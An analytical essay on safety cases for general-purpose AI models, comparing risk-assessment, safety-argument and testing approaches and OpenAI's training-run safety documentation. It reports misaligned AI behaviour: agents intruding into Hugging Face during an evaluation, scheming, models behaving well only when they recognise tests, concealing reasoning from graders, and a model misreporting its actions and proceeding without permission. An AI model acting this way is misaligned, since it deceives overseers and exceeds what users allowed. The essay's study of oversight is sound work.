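Rating the frequency is harder. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" means a probability between one in 1,000 and one in 10, or that the hazard "will occur several times". The missing allergies occur once in 10,000 notes, which is below that range, but they also occur ten times a year, which fits the second definition. For a model that answers a billion questions a day, even a one-in-a-billion failure will occur several times. Assessors therefore need to decide whether they are rating the risk to one user or to everybody. Khlaaf doesn't offer a way to estimate the probability of a failure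 and calls this an open problem.

Khlaaf's operational domain also restricts use less than a car's does. A car's software can stop the car from leaving the motorway. Only one of Khlaaf's five headings, the application, restricts what the system is for, and the other four help assessors find hazards. A developer can write "not for medical use" in its terms, but a doctor can still paste a patient's record into the chat window. The restriction works much better when a company builds the model into a single-purpose product, because the company can control the inputs and outputs.

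Car-parts suppliers, like developers of general-purpose models, may sell a product before they know where it will be used. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, allows them to develop a component as a "safety element out of context" by writing down what they assume about the vehicle, which the carmaker then checks. A model developer could do the same by stating, for example, that the model may omit details and that the buyer must check anything safety-critical. This would divide the work sensibly, but the developer could say far less about how the model will be used than a supplier can about how a brake sensor will be used.

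Some hazards arise before a model is put to any application. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, later reported that the agents were taking part in a cyber-security evaluation. An assessment of how hospitals or book clubs use the model would have missed this hazard. But a training run or an evaluation has a defined setting, with particular computers, tools and tasks, so the developer can treat it as one more application and assess it in Khlaaf's way.

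### Narrowing the harm instead

Researchers who write safety cases for the most advanced models usually make the problem manageable by restricting the harms they consider while leaving the uses open. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and co-authors proposed that a developer argue its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular deployment over a limited period. Feakins and colleagues report that Clymer's group defines a catastrophe by "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

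Restricting a safety case to catastrophic harm shortens the list of hazards, but it leaves out the ten hospital patients and may also leave out large harms that accumulate slowly. If one missing allergy in 20 leads to a death and 5,000 hospitals use the same model, about 2,500 people die each year. No single event would look like a catastrophe, and it's unclear whether the safety case would cover these deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal is a hazard only once the damage could reach billions of dollars, and who decides.

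Clymer and co-authors focus on the decision to deploy, and say that developers could adapt the method to decisions about further training. Feakins and colleagues' main objection is that this separates stages that affect each other. They want the developer to start the safety case before training, while there is still time to change the data or reject an architecture whose reasoning nobody could follow, and to maintain the case until the model is withdrawn. Otherwise the developer can argue only that tests found no problem, an argument Feakins and colleagues reject for aircraft engines.

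In one published example, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" appears directly above test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If 300 independent attempts at an attack all failed, the 3/p rule would support only the conclusion that fewer than about one in 100 such attempts succeed. The developer would need further reasons to conclude that there is "no risk", and the example doesn't give any.

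The criticism does not apply equally to everyone in the field. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Marie Buhl and co-authors, says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts design, training and safeguards as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses steps throughout a system's life. However, the paper's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. Khlaaf would most want to hear from those companies, because they know what the product is for.

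### What a development decision proves

Defenders of testing have a good reply, which is that developers can't calculate how a change in training data will limit a model. An engineer who thickens an engine's fan blade can calculate how much more force it will withstand, and the bird test then confirms the prediction. A developer that removes virology papers from the training data has to train the model and test it to find out what it can't do. Khlaaf, a critic of casual testing, observes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She concludes that even rigorous development techniques won't adequately remove the chance of failure.

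Feakins and colleagues give an example of risk reduction during development. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reported that extra training could reduce *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The training did reduce risk, but the developers only know this because they tested the trained model. If nobody can predict the effects of development decisions, a list of those decisions is weak evidence of safety until someone measures the result.

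Tests of a finished model can also miss a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When employees used it, it failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those. The testers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent. Running more of the same tests will make this figure more precise, but it will still be a tenth of the true rate. To judge whether to trust it, the testers would want to check the development records to see whether training had rewarded the model for spotting tests.

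Both sides therefore need evidence from training and from testing. Test results are needed to show what a training decision achieved, and training records help to show whether the test results are meaningful. Feakins and colleagues come close to combining the two in a worked example, which uses evidence from training, deployment and later monitoring to argue that a model won't lead to a catastrophe. The example illustrates the structure of the argument well, but its evidence comes from research on a variety of systems, so it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

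They are less convincing on how far a developer has to reduce the risk. They note that the severity appears to be infinite if a model might cause human extinction, and they suggest making the risk as low as reasonably practicable. But if the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability has infinite value, so no cost is ever grossly disproportionate and the developer can never stop reducing the risk. Someone has to put a finite value on the loss or set a maximum probability for it.

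### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training reinforces whatever scores well. OpenAI would ideally like the documentation to be a full safety case, but it calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

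OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning are a clear move towards the kind of evidence Feakins and colleagues want. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers would review the training tasks, both by hand and with AI agents, so that training doesn't reward a model for cheating. They would track whether models recognise tests and set a threshold at which to stop. They would also hide a model's written reasoning from the graders, because a model that earns points for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to conceal reasoning that looks harmful. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a training run that satisfies them may still produce a model that is unsafe to release.

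According to Bu Shuqing's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the proposal also has someone from another team look for weaknesses and write a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer the dissent. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company must be ready to pause training if a new problem undermines the case. The dissent is a good idea, but its author and everyone who can veto the run work for OpenAI.

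The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. Aviation regulators similarly learn from near misses.

By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

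### Who checks the developers

OpenAI had gathered evidence during development before it published the guidelines. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the models' behaviour and its safeguards, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is sensible, but the smaller runs count as evidence only if the larger model behaves similarly. OpenAI cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason rigorous safety cases are difficult.

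The following month it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. These results from testing the trained model were enough to stop its release. Tests can show that a model is unfit more easily than they can show that it is safe, because a few clear failures can be enough to rule it out.

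Outside assessors are beginning to examine training too. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months assessing four claims, the first of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. They will have access to training data and to *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material from their reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but points out that it gives evaluators less access than employees have, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them the same.

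Anthropic committed itself to a similar argument in its 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) records that the 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic also publishes a *system card* with each major model, which reports its tests and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues see such documents as implicit records of residual risk, and would like developers to state explicitly which risks remain and who accepted them.

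| Claim or decision | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Evidence from development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run may continue (OpenAI guidelines) | OpenAI | A dissenting colleague, senior leaders, auditors | Reviews of tasks and graders, earlier runs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra is unfit for release | OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers | None cited; tests of the trained model |
| Training did not reward subversion | No number given | Apollo Research | Training data, checkpoints, records of changes |
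| Risk from misaligned goals is acceptable (Anthropic's 2025 policy) | Anthropic | Anthropic, with its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust in high-risk cases | An explanation of the measures taken |

In May, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the basis for managing the most serious risks. The framework's thresholds describe what a model can do. A model that reaches the "Critical" level for cyber-security has dangerous abilities, but the likelihood of harm also depends on who can use it and whether the safeguards work, so the level describes the hazard better than the risk. OpenAI also wrote a separate governance document to meet new laws in California and the European Union, in which it says that standards such as ISO 42001 inform its approach. Khlaaf uses a draft of that standard as an example of something people confuse with a risk assessment. The standard helps a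 company organise its risk management, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a particular system is.

People who have worked inside these companies disagree about whether the present approach is careful enough. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned. In October he criticised the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wants precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. In July, OpenAI had said that its experience with its long-running model showed the value of iterative deployment. Limited use by employees did uncover that model's failures before a wider release, which supports OpenAI's view, but the method works only for failures that are tolerable the first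 time they happen.

### The four views applied

A disciplined process is the easiest of the four views to apply to a general-purpose model as it stands. A developer can record where its data came from, how it checked the graders and which version it tested, however people later use the model. But it cannot complete every step of learning assurance, because without an operational design domain nobody can tell whether the data are complete, so the records support a weaker claim than they would for a runway camera.

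An explicit safety argument needs a narrower claim. The developer can limit the claim to particular harms, as Clymer and co-authors do, or the company that builds a product can limit it to a particular use, as Khlaaf recommends. An argument about particular harms can overlook problems in a specific use, such as a hospital using the model for its notes, while an assessment of that use won't show whether the same model could help someone attack a power station. A developer and its customers could each write the part they know about, as long as somebody checks that the parts fit together.

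People who want to judge a general-purpose model by measured outcomes lack data on how often people use it for each purpose and how often somebody gets hurt. There is no equivalent of police crash reports for bad advice. New versions also arrive quickly. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after its predecessor. Waiting for outcomes is not an option when the harm could be catastrophic.

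The hospital could feasibly count missing allergies. If it checked 300,000 notes and found none, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence that they occur in at most one note in 100,000. Thirty hospitals of the same size would together write 300,000 notes in about five weeks, provided they all kept the same version of the model.

A design whose safety doesn't depend on the learned component also needs a narrower use. For the hospital's discharge notes, the code that copies the allergy list is simple enough for one engineer to check, and it works even if the model leaves out every allergy. No code that simple can decide whether an arbitrary answer to an arbitrary question will hurt someone, and a proposal such as guaranteed safe AI would first need a precise definition of harm for every use. The hospital's engineers can write that definition for discharge notes because they know what the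 notes are for.
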